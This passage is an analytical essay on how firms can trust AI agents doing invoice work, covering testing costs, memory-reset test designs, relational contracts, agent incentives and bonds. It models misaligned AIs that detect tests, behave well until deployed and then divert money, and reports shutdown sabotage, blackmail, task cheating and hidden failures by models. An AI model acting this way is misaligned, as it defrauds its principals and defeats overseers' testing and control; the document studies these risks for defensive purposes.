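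A larger fleet would shorten the test. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, and expected widespread deployment to be "the true test". But a company with 10,000 cars on the road has already taken most of the risk that a test is supposed to prevent.

Most of the evidence came from deployment. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel, nearly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes compared with the 58 implied by the human benchmark. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an earlier analysis by the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, covered about 50 million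 driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes.

Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so these figures don't settle the question about deaths. They do show that testing for more common faults takes much less evidence. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles on Waymo's benchmark, so about 14 million miles without a serious crash would be enough to show a lower rate. Waymo calls its road data "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case to decide whether its system is ready.

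AI agents that do office work are quicker to test because the firm can run many copies at once and get through 3,000 old invoices in a day. The expensive part is establishing the right answer for each invoice.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble the work ahead. In METR's repeated runs, described above, GPT-5 always succeeded or always failed on many tasks. If something similar holds for suppliers' invoice formats, 3,000 invoices from ten suppliers may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials. Even carefully designed tests can miss much of what they need to cover. Tuan and Sanyal generated test scenarios from a formal description of each industry's rules, and these covered 48% of the regulatory requirements on their list. The more common method, which starts from invented customer personas, covered 33%.

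Old cases may also be the wrong ones to test an agent on. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* points out that an agent with more options than a person will face different problems. For instance, an agent that can negotiate with suppliers will face disputes that don't appear in any clerk's old files.

### How updates shorten the payback period

A test pays off only while its result remains valid, so the relevant length is how long the agent stays in use. In the two-year subscription described earlier, each model lasts only three months, or 300 tasks. A perfect $2,000 test of one model saves $3,000 over those three months. The test that catches 70% saves $2,100, which barely covers its cost. If the operator changed the model every month, a perfect test would save only $1,000 per model, less than it costs, however long the subscription lasted.

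This assumes that tests of earlier models reveal nothing about a new one, which is too pessimistic. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a reply to the argument about self-driving cars, accepts that no fixed version of the software will be tested for hundreds of millions of miles until fleets are massive. But each revision closely resembles the one before, so tests of the earlier version still provide some evidence about the new one.

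A firm can't assume that a newer model will be more reliable. In METR's estimates from the previous section, the 50% horizon more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but the 80% horizon grew by less than half. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the 80% horizon fell, though the margins of error are wide and the fall may not be real. These estimates also cover only ability, so they don't show whether a new version is more likely to take risky shortcuts.

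Suppose there is a 2% chance that an update turns a suitable invoice agent into an unsuitable one. Over the next 300 tasks, a perfect retest would save only $600 on average, so the firm shouldn't repeat the full $2,000 test. If testing the new version costs $20 per new invoice, the firm should use about eight. But it already knows the right answers to its old test invoices. If running and marking those again costs $1 each, it should use about 67. It should keep the old invoices secret from the agent's operator, who could otherwise tune the agent to pass.

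An update can also affect parts of the agent other than the model. The bank's agent missed its sanctions matches because of a rule for converting names. Tuan and Sanyal therefore propose a certificate that applies to one version of an agent and the limits it works within. Agents with more autonomy would face more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. Waymo takes a similar precaution with hardware. When it was putting its system into a new model of car in July 2026, it began with a specialist on board despite its record.

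*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which applies principal–agent theory to AI, observes that the agent "is not fixed at the moment of delegation". The principal can limit later changes by contract. If the operator agrees to keep the same version for a year instead of three months, the invoice firm's test applies to 1,200 tasks instead of 300 and saves four times as much, but the firm goes without a year's improvements.

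### Agents that behave well only in tests

Testing an agent on old invoices can reveal that it makes mistakes, but may not reveal that it has aims of its own. An agent with such aims could recognise the test, behave well until it has passed, and divert money afterwards. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) model this problem in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*.

In the model, a principal doesn't know whether an AI is aligned or misaligned. The principal runs N tests that imitate the real task, then decides whether to deploy the AI. In each test and in real use, the AI chooses a good or a bad action. A misaligned AI gains R from a bad action in real use, loses 1 from a good one, and gets nothing if it is never deployed. If it can tell tests from real use, it behaves well in every test and badly once deployed, so the tests don't help the principal identify it.

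Chen and colleagues' solution relies on something a principal can do to software but not to people: copy the AI and reset its memory, so that every episode looks the same and any of them might be real. A misaligned AI then has to behave well at the same rate, γ, in tests and in real use. If it always behaves well, it gains nothing from deployment. If it never does, the principal won't deploy it. When the principal insists on good behaviour in all N tests, the misaligned AI's expected payoff is

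γᴺ × [R − (R + 1)γ]

The first factor is its chance of passing, and the second is what it can expect after deployment. The payoff is highest at

γ = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

A misaligned AI with R = 9 gains nine times as much from a bad action as it loses from a good one. Facing 10 tests, it behaves well 82% of the time and passes all of them 13% of the time. With 50 tests, its chance of passing them all falls to 0.2%. An AI with more to gain is more patient. With R = 99 and 100 tests, it behaves well 98% of the time and again passes them all about 13% of the time. But for any R, the chance of passing every test falls towards zero as the number of tests, N, grows.

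A misaligned AI that passes the tests still behaves well much of the time in real use, because it can't tell that the tests are over. Whether that makes it worth deploying depends on the stakes. If the invoice agent could divert $500 on a task that otherwise saves the firm $20, the firm breaks even when the agent behaves well 96% of the time. An AI with R = 9 will never behave well more than 90% of the time, so the firm should try to exclude it. One with R = 99 will behave well up to 99% of the time, so the firm could profit from using it even knowing that it is misaligned. The firm can profit this way only if it commits in advance to a pass mark and keeps to it, whereas excluding misaligned AIs requires no such commitment.

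The model has only one real task. If it had a thousand, and nobody caught the bad actions, both what the AI could gain from deployment and what it would lose by behaving well would be a thousand times larger, so the best γ would stay the same. A longer relationship would therefore make the AI no easier or harder to catch with a given number of tests. But it would multiply the harm from an AI that got through, which is a reason to run more tests.

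The weakest assumption is that the AI can't tell a test from real work. The result still holds if the AI gets partial clues, as long as no clue ever makes it certain, or nearly certain, that it is in real use. That condition is hard to meet. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, mention the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests. An invoice agent might be able to tell the difference just by looking at the dates on the invoices or checking whether the money had left the account. Resetting the agent's memory also conflicts with one of the benefits of a long relationship, since an agent that has dealt with a supplier for a year is useful partly for what it remembers.

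A principal can also leave the AI's memory intact and randomize the number of tests. If the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, a misaligned AI does best to misbehave at once, and there is only a 1% chance that its first task is real. But the principal must be willing to deploy the AI untested if the number drawn is zero. Chen and colleagues show by backward induction that this scheme fails completely without a binding commitment, starting from the last possible task, which the AI would know to be real.

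The model also assumes that the principal can grade every test correctly, which is harder for long and complicated work. It also leaves out what happens after a failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned AI has less reason to behave well if it expects a similar one to replace it.

### Limiting what an untested agent can affect

*Friend or Foe* uses no tests. A hospital knows from past data what share of patients need a treatment. It chooses which further facts about patients to give an AI, and the AI reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment. The hospital then treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need treatment. Each correct treatment gains 1 and each mistaken one loses 1. A misaligned AI can lie, but its report has to agree with the past data.

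A misaligned AI can still mislead the hospital badly with a report that matches the data. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and they are exactly the patients with a certain trait. The AI can report that nobody with the trait needs treatment and that two thirds of the others do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the overall rate, and the hospital treats the 60% of patients who don't need it.

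Fudenberg and Liang propose giving the AI only facts that identify rare groups. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI is given a fact that separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, it can cause at most 1% of patients to be treated by mistake. It can't mislead the hospital about the other 99%, because the data rule out that half of them need treatment. The same limit applies to an aligned AI, which can help at most 1% of patients.

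How much the hospital should disclose depends on how likely the AI is to be misaligned. In the 40% example, full disclosure gains 0.4 per patient in the best case and loses 0.6 in the worst, while disclosing only a fact that isolates just under 20% of patients gains or loses about 0.2. Full disclosure is best if the chance of misalignment is below one third, limited disclosure is best between one third and one half, and telling the AI nothing is best above one half.

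For AI agents, the weakest assumption is that the principal controls what the AI sees. The hospital's AI advises only on the facts it receives, but an agent with tools can find more, as the PocketOS agent did when it found its access token. Limiting an agent's information therefore also requires limiting where it can look.

Such restrictions cost little to set up but give up some benefit on every task, so they suit short relationships better than tests do. Suppose the invoice firm could avoid all losses from unsuitable agents by allowing only small payments to known suppliers, and that this halved the saving to $10 a task. That is still more than the $8 it expects from an untested agent with full permissions. A perfect test would let the firm use a suitable agent without restrictions and gain $18 a task on average, $8 more than with the restrictions. If the test cost $2,000, it would be the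 better choice only after 250 tasks with the same version of the agent.

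## Relational contracts: when the prospect of future work keeps an agent honest

Testing an agent doesn't stop its operator from diverting payments later. To prevent that, the firm must make honesty more profitable for the operator than diversion on every new task, and the prospect of further work can do this. A relational contract is an agreement that both sides keep because they value their future dealings, not because a court would enforce it.

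Hadfield and Koh trace the idea of relational contracts to Macaulay (1963), who described the informal agreements and norms that businesses rely on alongside their written contracts. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002) studied such agreements inside firms, where an employee may have no legal claim to a promised bonus but can leave if it never comes. Levin (2003) analysed how payments between the two sides support these agreements.

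Informal agreements matter because written ones leave gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) argue that aligning an AI system, or getting it to do what its designers intend, has the same problem. Designers specify a reward for the system to pursue but can't foresee every situation, so the reward is an incomplete contract. An instruction to pay every valid invoice within 30 days doesn't cover a supplier that sends the same bill twice under different numbers. A human clerk would fill that gap from a shared understanding of the job, and would also expect the employer to remember a bad decision. Hadfield and Koh ask how to build AI agents with a similar grasp of norms, and what kind of record-keeping or money would serve the same purpose for them as payments do in human relational contracts.

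A relational contract has one practical advantage over a lawsuit, which is that a firm can stop sending work without having to prove anything. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could not have foreseen. In court, an operator could offer that defence whenever its model did something strange.

### When cheating does not pay

Let g be what the operator gains by cheating on one task, s the chance that the firm catches it, and V the profit that the operator expects from all later tasks. If the firm ends the relationship whenever it catches the operator, cheating costs the operator sV on average. Honesty is therefore the better choice if

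g ≤ sV

To find V, let π be the operator's profit per task, and let δ be the value today of a dollar that the operator will earn only if the next task goes ahead. If the relationship has a 99% chance of surviving to the next task, and the wait is too short for interest to matter, δ is 0.99. The profit on the task after that is worth πδ², and so on, which gives

V = πδ + πδ² + πδ³ + … = πδ/(1 − δ)

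If the interest rate is zero, δ/(1 − δ) is the expected number of further tasks. For example, a 99% chance of continuing after each task means 99 more tasks on average.

In the invoice example, the operator earns $5 a task, could divert $500, and has a one in four chance of getting caught. For the operator to stay honest, the value of future work, V, must be at least $2,000. The operator must therefore expect at least 400 further tasks, or four months' work at 100 invoices a month. With only 99 tasks left, it does best to divert money on every task until the firm catches it, which would take about four thefts on average.

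The firm can change the figures in the condition.

| Change | Expected further tasks needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 400 |
| Firm catches half of all diversions | 200 |
| Operator earns $10 a task | 200 |
| Operator can divert at most $100 | 80 |

Paying more gets expensive when the relationship is short. With 100 tasks ahead, the operator would have to earn $20 on each. The extra $15 is more than the $8 per task the firm expects to gain from an untested agent.

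V includes only what the operator would lose if the firm dismissed it. Suppose the operator has a waiting list, and losing this firm would let it serve another client at a profit of $4 a task. Dismissal then costs it only $1 a task, and the firm needs 2,000 expected tasks instead of 400. Many software companies can add a client without dropping one, so they would lose the whole $5, but an operator short of computing power may not be able to.

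The operator also has to believe the firm's threat to switch agents. A firm that has built its accounts department around one agent may find it cheaper to forgive a theft than to switch. If the operator expects forgiveness half the time, the required number of tasks doubles to 800.

### How a known last task undoes the agreement

Backward induction predicts that cooperation fails from the first task when the end is known. The invoice figures show how this reasoning works and why it may take a while to affect behavior.

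Suppose the contract ends after exactly 2,400 invoices, and the firm trusts the operator until it catches a diversion. An operator that means to steal has a reason to wait, because if it is dismissed early it loses both its honest earnings and the chance to steal later. On these figures, it gains most by working honestly until 17 invoices remain and then stealing on every one until the firm catches it, which yields about $2,000 in thefts on average.

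A firm that works this out will stop delegating when 17 tasks remain, but that creates a new last task and moves the thefts 17 tasks earlier. Backward induction repeats this reasoning, 17 tasks at a time, until it reaches the first invoice.

Checking every payment in the final weeks doesn't help much, since it only makes the operator's last opportunity to cheat come earlier. Paying the operator $2,000 for finishing the contract with a clean record would work, because it would always have at least that much to lose, but this is a form of bond. Leaving the end date open is cheaper. Even then, the operator must always expect enough future work to stay honest. If it thinks each annual renewal has a one-in-five chance, just before a renewal date it expects only 300 more tasks, fewer than the 400 needed to keep it honest.

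In games of fixed length, cooperation between people breaks down more slowly than the theory predicts. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a study of cooperation in language models, draws on experiments by Selten and Stoecker (1986) and Embrey and colleagues (2018), which found that people typically cooperate for a while and then defect as the end approaches, with the first defection coming earlier as they gain experience. Mao and colleagues (2017) found that some people keep cooperating even when their partners defect, which can delay the breakdown.

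A fixed-term contract might therefore work for longer than backward induction suggests. Relying on this would be unwise with a large operator, which may have hundreds of contracts expire every year, giving it plenty of chances to learn.

### Whose future is at stake

The condition applies directly to the invoice operator because the same company would pocket the $500 and lose the future work. With AI agents, one party can misbehave and another can lose the future work.

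A running instance, meaning one copy of the model working on one task, usually stops when the task is over, however well it did. The underlying model may stay in service for months, but it earns nothing, and without a memory it has no record of how earlier tasks turned out. The developer normally retires it according to a release schedule, regardless of whether one firm was satisfied. The developer does earn money, but it may serve thousands of operators and hardly notice when one of their clients leaves over a failure, unless word of the failure reaches others. The operator therefore usually has the most to lose.

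If an agent misbehaves for reasons of its own, the threat of dismissal can still work indirectly, by giving the operator a reason to supervise the agent. But the operator will spend only what its own loss justifies. Suppose 1,000 tasks remain, so the operator has $5,000 to lose, and there is a 2% chance that the agent's misconduct will end the contract. Monitoring that halves this risk is worth $50 to the operator. If the misconduct would cost the firm $100,000, the same monitoring is worth $1,000 to the firm, so the operator will buy too little of it.

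If the agent itself gains nothing from continuing, V is zero and the threat of dismissal gives it no reason to resist even a small gain from cheating. But it won't necessarily cheat. Hadfield and Koh point out that most people dislike work, whereas developers can in principle design an AI agent's rewards so that it gains nothing by shirking. In that case g is also zero, and the firm needs no threat. But developers can't be sure what their agents have learned to pursue, and METR's finding that some models cheat on its tasks suggests that g is not always zero in practice.

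### Giving the agent itself a stake

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that the software around a model can give it a stake in the future. Su considers personal agents that keep an account, a memory and a stream of tasks for months, and proposes tying their future resources, such as computing budget, access to larger models and permission to use tools, to their verified results. The system would hold back part of the reward until the agent had been in service for a set number of reviews. In this framework, δ depends on the software around the model rather than on the model itself. Keeping the agent's memory and record raises δ, and wiping them cuts it to zero.

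Su claims only that an agent whose choices depend on its record can behave as if it valued the future, not that it wants or feels anything. For a reward to have this effect, the agent must be able to observe it before acting, and the reward must depend on verified results. It must also change what the agent can do or what it receives, so a computing budget the agent cannot spend is not an incentive.

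The paper's central result, the persistence theorem, gives the lowest δ at which careful work is worthwhile for an agent. For example, suppose the agent earns a $15 bonus for each success that the principal verifies, and the principal verifies half of all outcomes.

| | Careful work | Careless work |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 96% | 80% |
| Average bonus per task | $7.20 | $6.00 |
| Cost of effort | $3.20 | $1.00 |
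| Net value to the agent | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| Chance of a verified failure | 2% | 10% |

Careless work is worth $1 more on any single task. To prevent it, the principal withdraws the bonus for good after the first verified failure. Writing u_H for the net value of careful work and u_L for that of careless work, the theorem says that careful work pays if

δ ≥ (u_L − u_H)/u_L

which is 1/5 here. That is a remarkably low bar, since the agent need expect only a quarter of a further task.

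The bar is so low because the proof compares careful work forever, worth u_H/(1 − δ), with one careless task followed by nothing. This assumes that careless work always leads to a verified failure and that careful work never does. In the example, however, careless work usually goes unpunished, and careful work sometimes fails by accident.

Let q_H and q_L be the chances of a verified failure after careful and careless work. One careless task gains the agent u_L − u_H and raises its chance of losing the relationship by q_L − q_H. The relationship is also worth less than the proof assumes, because an accident can end it. Careful work therefore pays if

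u_L − u_H ≤ (q_L − q_H) × δu_H/(1 − δ(1 − q_H))

The next table keeps the net values at $4 and $5 and varies the chances of a verified failure. The last column gives the number of further tasks the agent must expect, before allowing for dismissals.

| Verified failures: careful work | Careless work | Lowest δ | Further tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (theorem) | 100% (theorem) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2% | 10% | 0.77 | 3.3 |
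| 5% | 10% | 0.87 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 12% | None | None |

In the last row, no relationship is long enough to keep the agent careful. Even a careful agent would lose its bonus after about ten tasks, so it never has more than $40 to lose. An extra 2% chance of losing $40 costs it 80 cents on average, which is less than the dollar it gains by being careless.

False accusations also make it harder for the invoice firm to keep its operator honest. Suppose the firm still catches a quarter of diversions but wrongly accuses an honest operator once in every 1,000 tasks, and ends the contract after any accusation. To stay honest, the operator must then expect about 670 further tasks instead of 400. If the firm makes a false accusation once in every 400 tasks, even an endless supply of invoices won't keep the operator honest. The firm could wait for several suspicious payments before ending the contract,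 but that also gives a dishonest operator more time to divert money.

In the example, raising the bonus from $15 to $27.50 makes careful work pay on every task, even if the agent has no prospect of future work. This follows from the paper's own condition, although Su also says that no bonus, however large, can sustain careful work under imperfect verification without that prospect. A long relationship can save the principal money on bonuses, but careful work doesn't always require one.

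### What Su's simulation and experiment tested

Su tested the framework in a simulation of 3,000-task workloads. The full system earned more than twice as much per unit of cost as an agent with a fixed prompt. Removing the long-term stake changed that return by 0.1%, while removing the component that chose a model and settings to suit each task cut it by 79%. In a further run, the stake raised effort by 2.2% when verification was weak and by 4.8% when it was stronger, although the theorem implies that a stake matters most when verification is weak. Su explains that the chosen settings made effort worthwhile even without the prospect of future work, and accepts that the theorem still needs a proper test.

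The simulation also assumes that effort fades without a lasting relationship. Its inputs include a decay constant of 60 tasks for the fixed-prompt condition, which means effort halves about every 42 tasks (60 × ln 2). The simulation's finding of that same half-life therefore isn't evidence about real agents.

In a narrower experiment, Su tested whether real language models perform differently when the prompt says that their bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success. The experiment ran 60 tasks, such as finding a free slot in several calendars, under each of four conditions, two of which used this incentive wording, for a total of 240 runs. With the model and its computing budget held fixed, the model completed 54 of the 60 tasks under neutral wording and 52 under the incentive wording. If the wording had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance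 about 62% of the time (p = 0.62).

That p-value compares only two sets of 60 runs out of the 240. Nearly all the failures were in the 15 scheduling tasks, so there was little room for the wording to help, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the other two conditions, Su sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model and allowed one retry on any task. Every task then succeeded under either wording, so the improvement came from these changes rather than from a stake in the future.

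The experiment didn't test a relational contract either. The promised employment was only a sentence in a prompt, and nothing the model did on one task affected the next. The tasks also offered no obvious reward for doing them badly, so g may already have been zero, in which case the threat of losing future work couldn't have improved the model's behavior.

Wording can matter when a model faces a choice between gain now and gain later. Jung and colleagues had small open models play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against programmed opponents, some generous and some exploitative. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, often calculated only the current round's payoff and defected. The researchers then added one sentence reminding the models that the best move in a single round might not give the highest total.

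With the reminder, Qwen3-8B became better at telling its opponents apart. The gap between its cooperation rates with generous and exploitative opponents grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. In ten-round games among several agents, the reminder also delayed the first defection. The reminder made no clear difference to a Llama model without the same reasoning training. Because the reminder only stated a fact about the game, telling an agent about real future interactions may be more useful than threatening it with invented ones.

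An agent that comes to value its future may also try to protect it. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism and a Claude model blackmailed people it believed were about to shut it down. Su acknowledges the danger and proposes to limit new agents' permissions and make resets easy. But an agent that expects frequent resets has less future to lose, so this precaution weakens the incentive. An agent that fears dismissal also has a reason to hide its failures, which would lower s. A stake held by the operator carries some of the same risk of concealment but gives the agent no reason to resist being switched off.

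### Language models in games of different lengths

Repeated games provide the most direct evidence on whether language models respond to a longer future. Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Benchmarks*, had six models play one another in a prisoner's dilemma that could end at random after each round. If both players cooperated, each earned 2 points, and if both defected, neither earned any. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 points and the cooperator lost 1.

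The condition g ≤ sV is easy to meet in this game. A player who betrays their partner gains 1 point, but the partner always notices, and if the partner never cooperates again, the betrayer loses 2 points in every later round. Cooperation can therefore hold whenever δ is at least 1/3, which means an average of at least half a further round. The researchers tried six values of δ from 0.70 to 0.95, which gave games averaging between 3.3 and 20 rounds, so cooperation was possible in theory in all of them.

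For most models, payoffs peaked at about 13 rounds (δ = 0.925), where cooperation was also near its highest. Beyond that, longer games helped some models and hurt others. The paper's sample games suggest that luck in the opening moves matters a great deal. Gemini and DeepSeek models cooperated throughout one 12-round game, but soon settled into almost constant defection in another of the same length with the seats swapped. Akata and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, an older model, didn't respond to changes in the chance that the game would continue.

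Some models behave as the theory of known endings predicts when they know the end is near. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini agents act as rival producers, each of which could profit by producing more than was good for the pair. The agents settled on 3.75 units each, the best output for both together. In round nine one agent raised its output to 4.5, and in the last round it chose 5.25, the amount that earned it most in that round alone. Its cooperation broke down only at the very end, much as people's often does. This is one illustrative run, and some of the study's prompts told agents how to signal cooperation and punish exploitation, so it doesn't show how often agents would behave this way unprompted.

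An apparent late collapse can also be a recording error. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) correct the first release of their study of seven models. They had described the games as having a random length with a known maximum, and had compared cooperation with the prediction that players who know when a game will end should always defect. In fact, every game lasted 15 rounds and the prompts never mentioned an end, so the prediction didn't apply.

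The recorded decline in cooperation, to about 76% in the late rounds, was also largely a logging error. Some models used up their word limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software logged each empty answer as a defection. Kimi K2 returned empty answers on 1,498 of its 1,920 moves. Among valid answers, cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% throughout.

Cooperation is much easier to sustain in all these games than in the invoice firm's case. In the game that Yue and colleagues used, an expected half a further round is enough to make betrayal unprofitable, while the invoice case requires an expected 400 further tasks. A model that cooperates when betrayal would gain it one point and always be discovered might still betray when the gain is worth a hundred tasks and the betrayal would usually go unnoticed.

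### People who play against AI

A relational contract also depends on how the human behaves. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2. After each round the game had an 80% chance of continuing, far above the 35% needed to support cooperation. Some participants could chat with the AI before every round, and others only before the first. The AI started each game with no memory of earlier ones. The comparison data come from an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in which people played the same game with each other, with a new partner each time.

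| Cooperation rate | Games 1–3 | Games 5–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI, one chat | 79% | 83% |
| Two people, one chat | 60% | 94% |
| Person and AI, chat every round | 83% | 82% |
| Two people, chat every round | 74% | 99% |

People cooperated readily with the AI from the start, but their cooperation hardly rose with experience, whereas human pairs started lower and ended close to full cooperation. Chatting before every round made no detectable difference to cooperation with the AI. The human games came from a separate experiment with shorter chats, so differences between the experiments could explain some of the gap.

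People also used different strategies against the AI than against each other. In the last three games with a single chat, an estimated 49% of people facing the AI used grim trigger, which means cooperating until the partner defects once, then never cooperating again. Among human pairs, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move and so allows cooperation to recover. With a chat before every round, 71% of people in human pairs cooperated whatever their partner did, compared with 12% of those facing the AI.

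Readiness to punish makes the threat behind g ≤ sV more believable. But grim trigger, which is also the rule in Su's theorem, works badly when failures can be accidental. It did little harm in the laboratory, where every defection was a choice and GPT-5.2 seldom strayed from its usual strategy. A firm that applied it to invoice errors would drop an honest operator after the first mistake. An operator that expects to lose the contract over an accidental error has less reason to stay honest in the meantime.

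## Bonds, escrow and enforced limits: security when there is little future to lose

An operator with only a few tasks left has little reason to fear dismissal. A bond gives it something else to lose. The operator deposits money or another asset before the work starts, and gets it back at the end unless the firm finds misconduct.

A fine also punishes misconduct, but someone has to collect it afterwards, and by then the operator may have spent the money or shut down. Insurance pays the victim from a third party's funds, so the wrongdoer may lose nothing. Escrow is money that a neutral party holds until the work meets agreed conditions. It is usually the customer's payment for the work, whereas a bond is the operator's own money, although a neutral party may hold that too.

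Bail is probably the most familiar bond. *The Bail System*, an economic analysis of American courts, lists three ways for defendants to guarantee that they will appear at trial: pay the court, pledge an asset, or have a third party take responsibility. A company that runs AI agents could use any of the three.

### How large the bond must be

Suppose again that the operator gains g by cheating on a task, the firm catches it with probability s, and the rest of the relationship is worth V to the operator. An operator that has posted a bond of B loses V + B if the firm catches it. Honesty therefore pays if g ≤ s(V + B), which means

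B ≥ g/s − V

On a one-off invoice, V is zero. The operator could divert $500 with a one-in-four chance of getting caught, so the bond must be at least $2,000. If the operator expects 300 further tasks at $5 each, V is $1,500 and a $500 bond is enough. With 400 or more such tasks ahead, the firm needs no bond.

Bonds therefore matter most in short dealings and near a known end. If the firm keeps the bond until it has checked the last task, the operator has no reason to cheat on the final invoice, so backward induction cannot start.

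Long runs have the opposite effect from long relationships. The formula assumes that the firm can catch one diversion before the next, but if it examines payments in batches, the operator can divert a whole batch first. The operator then loses no more from being caught once than it did before, while its gain grows with every invoice. The table assumes the operator keeps what it takes and the firm has a one in four chance of spotting each diversion.

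| Invoices between examinations | Bond with no further work | Bond with 300 further tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $500 |
| 10 | $5,300 | $3,800 |
| 100 | $50,000 | $48,500 |

A bond also costs the operator money even when nobody cheats. If tying up money costs the operator 10% a year, a $2,000 bond costs 55 cents a day. On a single invoice, this cost uses up the operator's $5 profit in nine days, so the firm has to finish checking and return the bond quickly. On a month's work of 100 invoices, examined one at a time, the same bond costs about 17 cents an invoice.

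### Deferred pay and price premiums

Employers rarely ask new staff for a deposit, but pay can have the same effect. To stop officials from taking bribes, *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposes paying them more than they could earn elsewhere and having them forfeit the later pay if caught. An entrance fee could recover the cost of the extra pay. Johnsen and Marcus (2020), in *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, apply similar reasoning to police officers, who have pensions to lose.

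Lazear (1979) extended the idea to ordinary careers. In the economist Lang's summary, workers in effect post a bond by accepting low wages early on. They get it back through higher wages later, unless the employer catches them shirking and fires them. Older workers then earn more than they produce, so the employer needs the arrangement to end on a set date, which would explain compulsory retirement.

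But deferred pay doesn't protect the employer at the start. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, compare it to a trust fund that the worker loses if dismissed. The worker shirks until the fund reaches the gain from shirking divided by the chance of detection (g/s in the notation used here). Suppose competition has cut the invoice operator's price until it only covers costs, and the firm withholds $5 of each payment. The withheld money takes 400 invoices to reach $2,000, and until then the operator gains by diverting payments. A $2,000 bond posted at the start would remove that gain from the first invoice.

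If workers can't post bonds, Akerlof and Katz find that the employer usually does best to pay them a premium of g/s at the end of their careers. The premium is a fixed cost per hire, so it costs less per year when careers are long. For the invoice firm, a $2,000 completion bonus would cost 83 cents an invoice over 2,400 invoices but $20 an invoice over 100. Akerlof and Katz add that an employer can put recent hires in jobs that are easy to monitor until their trust funds have grown. The invoice firm could similarly have a human release every payment at first.

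Deferred pay works much better near the end of a long contract. The firm can withhold the operator's usual $5 profit on each of the last 400 invoices and release it after a final check. On each of these invoices, the withheld money and the profit still to come add up to $2,000, so the operator never gains by cheating. The operator also doesn't have to put up any cash.

Profits can also work as a bond when neither side has withheld anything. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) studies sellers whose customers can't judge quality before buying. A seller will supply high quality only if the price includes a premium and the future premiums are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler call this premium "protection money". Competing sellers may spend the expected profits on assets such as an expensive sign, which becomes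 worthless if customers leave. The sign shows customers that the seller expects enough future business to pay for it.

An AI operator's spending on software that connects its agent to one client's accounts could provide the same evidence. But that spending provides no security near a known end to the relationship. Klein and Leffler point out that no price premium can guarantee quality if customers know which period is the seller's last. The seller then needs a bond that remains valuable after the last sale.

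### Bonds against carelessness

The bond needed to deter theft depends on how much the operator could gain by stealing. To deter carelessness, the bond has to be based on the firm's loss, because the operator may save only the cost of proper supervision while the firm loses far more.

In the earlier monitoring example, halving a 2% risk of a $100,000 accident was worth $1,000 to the firm but only $50 to the operator, which had $5,000 of future profit to lose. If the operator also forfeits a $95,000 bond after an accident, it has $100,000 to lose, and the monitoring is worth $1,000 to it too. To make the operator as careful as the firm would want, the bond should therefore equal the loss minus V, assuming that accidents are always detected.

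A bond can also help the firm avoid unsuitable agents. Suppose the operator earns $5 a task and must pay $2,400 from its bond for every botched invoice. An unsuitable agent would then cost the operator $120 a task on average. If the operator doesn't know which kind of agent it has, the expected cost is $12 a task, still more than the $5 it earns, so it would have to test the agent or turn the job down.

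This could be cheaper than having each firm run its own test. An operator with 50 similar clients could run a $2,000 test once, at a cost of $40 per client. The firm would still need to notice the botched payments to claim the money, so it would still have a reason to run its own tests for faults that stay hidden.

### Who can post a bond for an AI agent

The agent itself usually can't post a bond, because it owns nothing. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) points out that the law also doesn't generally recognise the agent as a person who must answer for a breach. Even if it did, a legal duty wouldn't by itself give the agent a reason to care.

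Researchers can give agents something to lose inside a game. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of language models cross a board by giving up coloured chips, which they often needed from each other. A player earned 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over. In one version, players could promise to use their own chips for each other's moves and then break the promise. In another, they negotiated a contract that software carried out, and a player who couldn't supply a promised chip scored zero.

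Across six models, Wyse and colleagues found that contracts the models negotiated themselves could produce better cooperation than ordinary trading. The contracts' penalty, a loss of points, works only if the models are trying to maximise their scores, as the experiment asked them to. A deployed agent with different aims might not be deterred by it.

Operators can post real money as a bond, and some blockchains already have systems for this. Participants lock up digital tokens (staking) and lose some of them if they break the rules (slashing). Ethereum, for example, requires at least 32 ether from each validator, a participant that helps confirm transactions. If a validator signs two conflicting blocks, its signatures prove the violation. The chance of losing the bond, s, is therefore close to 1, so a bond only slightly larger than the gain from cheating is enough. Misconduct by an AI agent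 is often much harder to prove.

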